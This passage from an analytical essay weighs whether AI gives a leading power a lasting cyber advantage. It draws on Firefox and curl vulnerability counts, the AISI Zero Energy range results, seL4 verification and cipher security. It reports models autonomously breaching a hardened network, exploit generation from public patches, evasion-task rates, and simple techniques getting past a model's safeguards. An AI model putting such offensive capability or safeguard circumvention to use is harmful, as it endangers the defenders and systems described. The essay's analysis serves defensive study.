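| 8 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 2 months | 8 | 32 |
| 1 month | 64 | 1,024 |

The last column is the relevant one for defences already in place, because they reflect what the leader could do ten months ago.

How much these multiples matter depends on the contest. If capability works like investment in the ratio form, an attacker with 2.4 times the defender's capability wins 71 percent of the time, and one with 64 times wins 98 percent. Against a saturated defence, neither multiple changes the attacker's chance of winning.

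Vitalik Buterin said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, the ratio between someone slightly ahead and everyone else starts to increase. His worst case is a "step function", in which whoever first discovers a great leap, such as a way to multiply compute by 100, uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else can.

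Something like the middle case may already be happening in cybersecurity. The midpoint of AISI's measured lags fell from 8 months to 5.5. If the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 over the same period, the leader's multiple rose from 2 to about 2.25 even though the lag shrank. This is only suggestive, because the two sets of estimates don't cover exactly the same dates. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten even the faster trend. A shorter lag is therefore poor evidence that followers are reducing the leader's advantage.

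### Who controls the supply

So far, capabilities have simply reached followers after a delay. In 2026, companies and governments also chose who would get them.

In April, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release and gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). About five months after the announcement, the study reported that similarly capable models were available to attackers. Members of such a programme don't have to wait for access, so their window of vulnerability lasts only as long as they take to deploy the defences. But the members named by CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, are all American companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan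 Chase. Other countries benefit when these companies repair products that everyone uses, but they get much less help with software that only their own ministries or power companies run.

Two months later, the US government showed how quickly it could cut off the supply. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. It covered citizens of allied countries and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone because it had no way to verify nationality in real time. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2,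 not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complained that the government had denied defenders the most advanced model just as attackers gained open-weight models nearly as good.

The government lifted the controls on June 30. An 18-day interruption does little harm to a defender with months of repairs ahead, but in a real confrontation the leader would presumably cut off its opponent first and for much longer. Access to the leader's AI can help a follower against criminals and other states, but a follower that fears the leader needs AI that the leader can't withdraw.

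Open weights give followers defensive AI that nobody can recall once they have downloaded it. Open models can also help where closed models refuse. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that involved OpenAI's models. Guardrails prevented American frontier models from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

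Attackers other than the leader can also use open-weight models. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Open weights therefore protect a follower better against the leader, which already has stronger AI, than against other attackers.

New releases of open models are not guaranteed either. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai withheld the model's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. Axios reports that the Trump administration appears to be considering ways to regulate open models. If releases stopped, followers would keep the models they had already downloaded but fall another month behind the leader every month.

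Followers also need the compute to run these models. CNAS warns that the most powerful capabilities increasingly require heavy computation each time someone uses them. Defenders may then be unable to run them across the whole attack surface, while an attacker can still run them against one part of it. Followers start with little compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries combined.

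Governments may still be able to afford one basic check of every system. AISI estimated that one long run in its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched or nearly matched. If checking or attacking one real system cost $46, an attacker who tried ten systems would pay $460, while a defender who checked 100,000 would pay $4.6 million, which most governments could afford.

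Deeper searches cost more but make a large difference. In Lyptus's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of two million tokens (small units of text) and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. Lyptus found that the length of task models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so using five times as much compute was worth about ten months of progress. A follower with plenty of compute might therefore make up for a six-month lag on the systems that matter most, but a leader with most of the world's compute can extend its lead in the same way.

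Even a follower with good models and enough compute may be slow to use them. Murphy and Stone describe "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install security updates. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying these updates within two weeks. Delay also helps attackers much weaker than the leader, because a published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports experiments in which GLM-5.3 used fixes that had not yet reached users to produce working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

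BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged deployment may take years for critical infrastructure. If a country gets a defensive AI 6 months after the leader, and its power and water companies need another 24 months to deploy the defence, they are exposed for 30 months. Halving the lag behind the leader would cut that to 27 months, while halving the deployment time would cut it to 18. Such a country would gain more from deploying defences faster than from catching up with the leader's AI.

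## Finding, fixing and proving software: whether flaws run out

Software is one of the areas where the threshold view is most likely to hold, because no attacker, however capable, can use a flaw that has been repaired. In 2026, AI models searched some of the world's most closely inspected programs for flaws several times. The results give a first indication of whether those programs are close to running out of them.

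### From a flaw to a repaired machine

After someone reports a flaw, the program's maintainers have to check that the report is right, judge how much harm the flaw could do, write a fix, test it and publish a new version. Makers of other products that contain the program then have to adopt the new version. Finally, the owner of each machine has to install it. Until then, the flaw on that machine is as useful to an attacker as it was before the report.

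AI has sped up the first step, finding flaws, the most. In two weeks early in 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, 112 reports based on the work of its model Claude Opus 4.6, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Few projects could absorb reports at that rate. When OpenAI announced a scheme to help the maintainers of open-source software in *Patch the Planet* (2026), it acknowledged that many of them already had more reports to sort through and no more time or resources to do so.

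If a model reports 100 real flaws a week and the maintainers can fix 40, then after ten weeks 600 known flaws are still open. A model that searches twice as fast would raise that to 1,600. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula for zero-days leaves out this backlog because it treats a flaw as closed once the defender has found it.

AI is also starting to help fix flaws. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that AI tools can often suggest a patch for a problem they find, though it usually isn't a complete fix. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes tools meant to automate the whole process from finding a flaw to patching it, and Anthropic has published advice on building AI agents that write and check fixes.

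Mozilla is close to the best case. It has its own security engineers, and most copies of Firefox update themselves. In September 2026 it also began releasing new versions more often, every two weeks according to OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026). If developers finish fixes at random times, cutting the interval between releases from four weeks to two shortens a fix's average wait from two weeks to one. A power company that depends on old control software may never get a fix if the supplier has closed.

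Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, its security model GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, and developed working exploits for 948 of them. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had managed 166 with the same research tools. Many of these flaws presumably have fixes already, but a fix doesn't protect a machine until its owner installs it. The tests suggest that on unpatched machines, better AI has made many known but mostly theoretical flaws usable, without anyone needing to find new ones.

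### Firefox after Mythos

Firefox is a hard test for anyone looking for flaws, because its code is public and professionals have gone over it for two decades. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month through 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 then found 22 security flaws in two weeks. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025.

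An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found many more flaws, 271 of which were fixed in Firefox 150, released in April 2026. Of these, 180 were of high severity, Mozilla's rating for flaws that an attacker can exploit when a user does something normal, such as visiting a web page. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes that month. Heal Security reports that 41 of the other 152 came from outside Mozilla. The remaining 111 came in roughly equal parts from Mythos fixes in other releases, from other AI models and from fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program masses of unexpected input. Mythos therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the month's fixes.

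Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, drew a hopeful conclusion in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026). Holley says browser makers had until then quietly accepted that they would never get rid of every flaw. They tried instead to make attacks so expensive that only someone with a practically unlimited budget could afford one, and would hesitate to waste it. That strategy works against criminals, but not against an AI leader seeking world domination, which could afford such attacks.

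Holley thinks AI changes this because it closes the gap between the flaws that machines can find and those that only people can find. Before, an attacker could spend months of skilled labour on finding one flaw, and the defender could not afford to search the whole browser that way. Once a machine can find everything that a skilled person can, the defender can search everywhere cheaply. "The defects are finite," Holley wrote, "and we are entering a world where we can finally find them all." Holley's team had found no category of flaw that people could find and Mythos Preview could not, and had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Holley doubts that future models will discover wholly new kinds of flaw in Firefox, because its code is modular so that people can reason about it.

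Nobody disputes that a fixed program contains a finite number of flaws. The more important claim is that defenders can now find them all. Mythos Preview found no flaws in Firefox that a human could not have found, but this is weaker evidence for that claim than it looks, because the model could report only the flaws it was able to find. If Firefox had contained others that were too subtle for it, the list of 271 would have looked the same. Holley's argument about modular code is better because it gives a reason to expect a limit, instead of inferring one from what a single model failed to find. But the argument depends on people still being able to understand the code, and Holley warns in a footnote that this may not hold for code written by AI.

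By October, six months after Holley's announcement, the flow of fixes had not dried up. Firefox 159 repaired 167 flaws, as Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reported. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) breaks these down into 108 of high severity, 52 moderate and 7 low, with none in the top category, critical. The published figures count different things, though:

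| Period in 2026 | Firefox flaws | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| February and March | 60 to 70 a month | All security fixes shipped |
| April | 423 | All security fixes shipped |
| June 16 | 42 | Flaws listed in one security bulletin |
| October 27 | 167 | Flaws listed for one release, after the change in counting |

The June figure, from Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026), doesn't show that flaws ran low by June and then came back, because Mozilla used to bundle the memory errors it had found itself into a single entry. One of the 42 entries in June may therefore have stood for dozens of flaws. Mozilla now publishes an entry for every bug, according to its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) add in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that software makers don't have to list the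 flaws they find internally, so these counts are not a reliable measure of security.

October's count is probably more comparable to April's, since both count each bug separately. If every two-week release fixed 167 flaws, Mozilla would be fixing about 360 a month, not far below April's 423. One release is too little to establish a rate, but the browser doesn't look nearly out of flaws.

OpenAI's results point the same way. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that the company attributes 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws to GPT-6 Cyber, and that Mozilla rated them all as high severity. Mozilla's list for Firefox 158 credits an OpenAI researcher, Amy Burnett, with at least six high-severity flaws, and Mozilla reportedly credited OpenAI again in the list for Firefox 159. The 81 may therefore overlap with the 167, so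 adding them could count some flaws twice. GPT-6 Cyber also showed that 30 flaws already on record were more serious than previously thought. Such misjudgements matter because a defender with a backlog will have given those repairs low priority.

These later finds have at least two explanations, with very different consequences for a follower. GPT-6 Cyber and its rivals may be finding old flaws that Mythos Preview missed, in which case each new generation of AI exposes more of them. Or they may be finding flaws that Mozilla's developers have added since April, in which case the old flaws could be running out while new code adds others. Telling these apart would require knowing when each flaw entered the code. The versions of Firefox that Mozilla supports for years, such as Firefox 115 from 2023, would make a cleaner test than the main version, because they receive repairs but few new features.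 If increasingly strong models found fewer and fewer flaws in Firefox 115, Holley's prediction would be coming true there.

New code need not defeat the defender, but it makes it hard to remove every flaw. Suppose each release adds 50 new flaws and each scan finds 80 percent of the flaws present. The number left after a scan then settles at about 12 for as long as developers keep adding code at that rate. Scanning new code before release is better, since users never receive the flaws that the scan catches. The curl developers already do this, and Stenberg says they merge fewer bugs as a result, though they still merge some.

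A browser also has more than one layer of defence. Firefox runs each website inside a sandbox, a walled-off process with few privileges, so an attacker generally needs one flaw to take over the page and another to escape the sandbox. Anthropic found that the sandbox would have made the exploits Claude Opus 4.6 developed less effective. Layers make saturation easier, because a defender that closed every way out of the sandbox would be fairly safe even with hundreds of flaws inside it. Mozilla hasn't done that either, since its list for Firefox 158 includes at least four sandbox escapes and Security NEXT describes more in Firefox 159.

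### A smaller program, closer to the end

curl is a much smaller target than a browser, with 176,000 lines of code, and runs in some twenty billion installations. Its developers had been using AI tools for eight to ten months before anyone pointed Mythos at it. Those tools, mainly from the companies AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, of which probably a dozen or more concerned security flaws.

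In May 2026 Stenberg received the results of a Mythos scan, which listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After some hours, curl's security team rejected three as false alarms and classed another as an ordinary bug. The fifth was a real security flaw, of low severity. The scan also described about twenty bugs unrelated to security, and found no memory errors like those that dominate Firefox's lists.

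Mythos, a strong new model, found almost nothing in curl, a program of moderate size whose developers have rewritten each line about four times on average. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing. An equally good explanation, which Stenberg partly accepts, is that earlier tools had already found the easy flaws. If so, curl is the best evidence so far that flaws do run out, at least those that the AI of early 2026 can find.

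But reports of further suspected problems arrived while Stenberg was still drafting the article. "We have not reached the end of this yet," Stenberg wrote. AISLE claims that other AI systems find flaws that Mythos missed. AISLE sells one of those systems, so its claim alone is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier finding in *HoF-Bench* that ten models together found many more flaws than the best one alone.

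Stenberg also expects that any project that has not yet used AI tools on its code will find huge numbers of flaws when it does. Most of the software that runs only in one country's ministries, hospitals or power companies has probably not been checked this way. A follower's exposure depends much more on that software than on curl.

### Estimating how many flaws are left

A defender can estimate how many flaws remain by searching the same program twice. Biologists use the same method to count the fish in a stretch of river, by removing one catch and seeing how much smaller the next one is. Suppose the program has N flaws and each search finds the same fraction, p, of those still there. The first search finds C1 = pN flaws, and the developers fix them all. The second finds C2 = p(N − C1), which equals C1(1 − p). The ratio of the two catches therefore gives p, and dividing the first catch by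 p gives the total:

N = C1² / (C1 − C2)

If the first search finds 300 flaws and the second finds 240, each search is catching a fifth of the flaws present when it starts, and the original total is N = 300² / (300 − 240) = 1,500. The two searches have removed 540, so 960 are left, and a third search should find 192.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes because it divides by the difference between the two counts. If the second search had found 250 flaws instead of 240, the estimated total would be 1,800. New code also distorts the estimate. If developers add 100 flaws between the two searches and the second search finds a fifth of them, C2 rises to 260 and the estimate to 2,250.

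The method fails when the second search uses a stronger model, because the two searches no longer find the same fraction of the flaws present. Suppose there are 1,500 flaws, and the first model finds 20 percent of them while the second finds 24 percent of the rest. The searches find 300 and 288 flaws, and the formula estimates a total of 7,500. If the second model finds 25 percent, both searches find 300 and the formula divides by zero. The Firefox figures of 22 and then 271 give an estimate of about minus two flaws. Those figures show only that Mythos Preview searched far better, or far longer, than Claude Opus 4.6.

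Using the same model twice avoids that problem but leaves a worse one for a follower. Suppose 500 of the 1,500 flaws are easy, and each search by the follower's AI finds 60 percent of the remaining easy ones, while the other 1,000 are beyond it. The first search finds 300 flaws and the second finds 120, so the formula estimates a total of 500. The follower would conclude that it had only 80 flaws left to find, when 1,080 remained and the leader might be able to find them all. Repeated searches with one model therefore estimate only how many flaws that model can still find. This helps a follower judge the threat from attackers with similar AI, but not the threat from a leader.

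### What a patch gives away

Repairing a flaw can also endanger users who haven't yet installed the update. Anyone who compares the old and new versions of the program can see what the developers changed and learn roughly where the flaw was. This used to take an expert days or weeks, which gave users some time to update. The Firefox experiments by Ament and colleagues showed that AI has cut both the time and the cost.

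Braun and Kerschbaumer explain that Mozilla keeps its reports on security bugs private until most users have received the update. But Firefox is open source, so the repaired code is public, and anyone using an AI model that can read code has less need of the report. Faster releases help more, since they shorten the time between a fix appearing in the code and users getting it. Even then, some users update late. If 95 percent of ten million machines install a repair within a month, half a million still have a flaw whose location is now public.

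This mostly helps attackers weaker than the leader, so organisations that are slow to repair their software become less safe from those attackers when other defenders repair theirs quickly. A follower with many slow organisations may be worse off for a while because of the AI-driven repair of the world's software, even if nobody has attacked it yet.

Automatic updates are a good remedy for most software, but the updater is another program that attackers can target. The first flaw on Mozilla's list for Firefox 158 was in the part of the browser that installs updates.

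### Removing whole families of flaws

Searching for flaws cannot prove that none are left, so to reach a known threshold, a defender needs some way of ruling flaws out without finding them.

One way is to change the programming language. OpenNET reports that most of the 167 flaws in Firefox 159 came from errors in handling memory, such as writing past the end of a storage area or using it after the program has released it. Rust, a language Mozilla helped create, rejects most code with such errors before it runs. A developer who rewrites a component in Rust removes nearly all such errors from it, including those that only the leader's AI could have found.

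Holley notes that Rust deals with some very common kinds of flaw but not all, and that Mozilla can't stop everything else to rewrite decades of older C++ code. AI that translates code reliably would greatly reduce the second problem. It would not affect the first, because a program in Rust can still show a private file to the wrong person.

### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification can rule out that sort of error too. It requires a specification, an exact statement in mathematical logic of what the program should do, and a proof that the code always meets it. A computer checks every step of the proof. Vitalik Buterin is optimistic about software security partly because he hopes AI will make such proofs require little work.

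The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is a small core of an operating system. It shares out the computer's memory and processor time and keeps the programs that run on it apart. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, then at the Australian research centre NICTA, completed the proof in 2009. They worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract specifies what each operation does, the second adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third is the code itself, about 8,700 lines of C. They proved that the code can do only what the second description allows, and that the second allows only what the first allows, so the code can do only what the abstract specification permits.

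If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never writes outside its own memory and never gets stuck in an endless loop, which rules out several familiar kinds of attack. Later proofs showed that a program running on seL4 can't read or alter data without the authority to do so. Another proof extended the result from the C code to the machine code that the processor runs, so users of some versions don't need to trust the compiler that translates C into machine code.

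The proof's guarantee does not depend on the attacker's ability, which makes it very attractive for the threshold view. If the theorem is true, no input can make the kernel break its specification, so no AI can find one, however capable it is. The proof effort also uncovered 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 that testing and use had already found.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also tested seL4 in practice. It had engineers install seL4 on the mission computer of an unmanned helicopter, then gave a team of professional hackers control of one of the programs running on it. The hackers could not break out of that program to interfere with the rest of the system. Because they were people working for only weeks, the exercise is a weak test of what a leader's AI could do, and the case for seL4 rests on the theorem.

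### What proofs cost, and what AI changes

The whole seL4 project took about 20 person-years. The proof took 11 of these, and most of the rest went on reusable tools and methods. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, more than 20 for every line of C. Because proofs took so much work, hardly any software was verified except a few kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries.

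AI can now do much of this work. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave AI models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded 82 percent of the time in Dafny, a language in which automatic tools fill in much of the proof, but 44 percent in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust, and 27 percent in Lean, where the model has to write out more of the proof itself. On the narrower task of completing Dafny proofs, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. The programs were far smaller than a kernel. But models have improved a great deal since 2025, so these figures understate what AI can do by the end of 2026.

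By a rough calculation, proofs for curl would take about 220 person-years if they needed as much work per line as those for seL4. If AI cut the human labour a hundredfold, that would fall to about two, which even a small country could fund many times over. A program of 20 million lines, roughly the size of a browser, would go from about 25,000 person-years to 250. These figures are probably too low for both programs, because the seL4 team designed its kernel with the proof in mind and most software is much messier.

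Another advantage of proofs for followers is that a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, and the program that checks it can be small enough for experts to inspect. A follower can therefore rely on a proof from the leader's AI, or from an open-weight model it distrusts, once it has checked the proof on its own computers. It can't do the same with a report that a model has searched the code and found nothing, because the model might have missed a flaw, or found one and not reported it. Once the proof exists, the follower can stay protected without keeping up with the leader's AI, as long as it repairs the proof when it changes the code.

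### What proofs leave out

Every proof depends on assumptions, and a strong attacker will look for a false one. The specification may be wrong or leave out something that matters. Researchers had proved security properties of WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, years before Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed in 2017 that an attacker could still decrypt traffic. The proofs were correct but did not cover what happens when a device installs the same encryption key twice. AI can write both specifications and proofs, but someone still has to judge whether a specification matches what people want, which no proof checker can do.

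Hardware is another gap. The original seL4 proof assumed that the processor works as its manual describes, and that some start-up code and a few hundred lines of low-level code were correct. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the design of common processors that let one program read another's secrets even though the software was behaving correctly. The secrets leaked through small differences in timing, which seL4's proof of confidentiality does not cover. A follower could verify the design of its chips too, but it would still depend on a factory, often in another country, to make them as designed. Any proof eventually rests on assumptions about physics or a supplier, and a leader with much better science may know something about either that the follower doesn't.

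The proof for seL4 also covers only the kernel. It guarantees that a compromised program can't reach data it has no authority to access, so a follower could use a small verified core to separate large unverified programs and limit what an attacker gains from each. But a bank's payment software must have authority over payments, and a flaw in that software lets an attacker misdirect them even when the kernel works perfectly. The proof also doesn't stop an attacker from getting an administrator's password through a bribe or a convincing phone call and then doing whatever the administrator could do.

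## Hardened networks, encryption and infrastructure against newer models

A proof like the one for seL4 covers one small program, but a ministry or a power company runs thousands of programs across a network. Such organisations usually follow a standard's recommended practices, have experts review the design, and then regard the network as hardened. If the threshold view holds for networks, a strict enough standard should keep protecting them as attackers improve. AISI has run three OpenAI models against one hardened network.

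### Three models against one network

AISI measures models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break through without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI had deliberately left a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range with stronger controls and no planted route.

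Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the protections. The corporate, management and research systems are in separate domains. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and automated software guards them against intrusion. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and AISI told it only to take administrative control of the research systems.

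| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. Even that rate would do little to protect a defender, since an attacker who failed could pay another $168 and try again. Both Astra models also did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its ranges before.

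In its test, AISI switched off the safeguards that restrict the public versions of these models, but a leader attacking with its own model would do the same. A more important limit for a follower is that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services that they should have reached only by breaking into an outer machine first. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares this to starting with a foothold inside the company. A leader that had bribed an employee might also start there, but the test is weak evidence that these models could have got in from outside.

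Zero Energy was also easier to attack than it could have been. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that isolates stored login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the model fewer ways in but also less to search through. However, AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the model's results.

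Even with these limits, the test suggests that a follower is vulnerable if its defences are one model generation old. If it had checked this network with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, every attack would have failed, though AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. With GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the attack succeeded every time. Open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, so a follower that depended on them in November would probably have been testing its networks with a model no better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

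The NCSC's advice after the test is close to the relative view. KBY Technologies reports that the agency considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The agency also warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security capabilities, supports that caution. In Irregular's tests, the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Irregular's targets may have been harder than a network where the attacker already had a foothold and a protection was missing.

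Neither result shows whether a network can become safe after enough rounds of attack and repair. To find out, AISI would have to close every route the models found, attack again with the same models until they failed, and then bring in a stronger one. If each new generation found fewer routes than the last, networks would be approaching the point at which they become safe. A hundred runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would come to only $16,800, but the repairs would cost far more, and some might stop staff from doing their jobs.

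### Detection, delay and friction

Nobody was watching Zero Energy. It had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. In a real organisation, an intruder has to finish before someone cuts it off. Suppose that defenders are equally likely to catch it in any hour, and that it takes them τ hours on average. The intruder's chance of completing an attack that needs t hours is then

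P = e^(−t/τ)

If τ is 10 hours, an attack as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run would succeed 1.4 percent of the time. An attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would succeed 21 percent of the time, and one as long as its fastest run 59 percent. To get back to 1.4 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, defenders would have to catch intruders in 3.6 hours on average. A fixed average detection time therefore gives less protection as attackers speed up, even if they get no better at hiding.

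An intruder that tries to hide may have to work more slowly, and newer models may not be much better at hiding. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52 percent of evasion tasks, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the average success rate on vulnerability research and exploitation rose from 85 to 100 percent. If that pattern holds elsewhere, each new generation of models will weaken detection less than it weakens barriers to intrusion. The NCSC also thinks attacks by the latest models would likely be detectable.

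Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argue that defenders can delay and obstruct attackers. In the formula, this raises t instead of lowering τ. A defender who made GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack take twice as long would cut its chance of success from 21 percent to about 5 percent. Decoy machines and more internal barriers can slow an intruder, but a cleverer model would probably get past them faster.

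Some delays don't shrink as attackers improve. A bank can refuse to carry out very large transfers until 24 hours after the request, and a power company can require two people to turn a key before anyone changes its safety settings. If τ is 10 hours, a 24-hour wait limits the attacker's chance of success to about 9 percent however fast its AI is, unless the attacker can get round the rule. Such rules come closer to the threshold view than anything in Zero Energy, but organisations can use them only for actions that can wait.

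Faster detection probably requires defensive AI that acts without human approval, which defenders are reluctant to allow. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One reason is that an attacker loses little if its AI crashes a machine by mistake, whereas a hospital may harm patients if its defensive AI wrongly disconnects a ward.

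So far, most attackers haven't needed anything like Zero Energy's original research. In November, the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Basic precautions still stop many of these attackers, but they would not stop a determined AI leader.

### Ciphers with a proof and ciphers without one

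Some ciphers can hold out against any attacker, whatever its intelligence or computing power. The best known is the one-time pad. The sender and receiver share a secret key made of random bits, as long as the message, and use it only once. The sender combines each bit of the message M with the matching bit of the key K, leaving the bit unchanged if the key bit is 0 and flipping it if the key bit is 1. The receiver repeats the operation to recover the message:

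C = M ⊕ K, and M = C ⊕ K

Someone who intercepts C learns nothing about M except its length. For every possible message of that length, exactly one key would have produced C, and all keys are equally likely. An intercepted seven-letter message could be ADVANCE under one key and RETREAT under another, and no calculation from C can show which was sent. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the proof in 1949. Formally, P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m) for every message m, which means that seeing the ciphertext doesn't change the probability of any message.

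Shannon also proved that any cipher with this property needs a key at least as long as the message, which makes it awkward to use. The two sides have to exchange keys in advance, keep them secret and never reuse them. American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 Soviet messages from the 1940s because a Soviet supplier had printed some pages of key more than once. A one-time pad alone also doesn't stop an attacker from altering a message in transit, although there are authentication methods with equally strong proofs.

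A government can meet these conditions for its most important links. From 1963, the Moscow–Washington hotline used one-time keys, which each side delivered through its embassy. Today a courier could carry a terabyte of random key on a small drive, enough to encrypt about four years of continuous speech on an ordinary digital phone line. This method is impractical for online shops, which would have to send a courier to every new customer.

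Nearly everyone therefore uses ciphers with short keys, which are secure only if some mathematical problem is hard. These ciphers protect a follower with cheap computers from a leader with most of the world's compute, provided the leader can only guess keys. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker testing a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. An attacker with a million times as much computing power would still need about 11 million years, and the defender could cancel that advantage by adding 20 bits to the key.

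The danger is that an attacker finds a better method than guessing the key. RSA, one of the internet's main ciphers, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a much larger number. In 1977 its inventors published a 129-digit number as a challenge, and one of them, Ronald Rivest, estimated that factoring it would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 about 600 volunteers factored it in months, using faster computers and much better mathematics. Nobody had proved that factoring was hard, so nothing ruled out faster methods.

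AI has begun to find such methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two that its researchers found in July with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or published a program. The other is a new attack on reduced versions of AES, the most widely used cipher for data whose sender and receiver already share a key. Neither affected any system in use. Cryptographer Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack takes a few hours to run against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can check that it works. A small speed-up against AES is much harder to verify.

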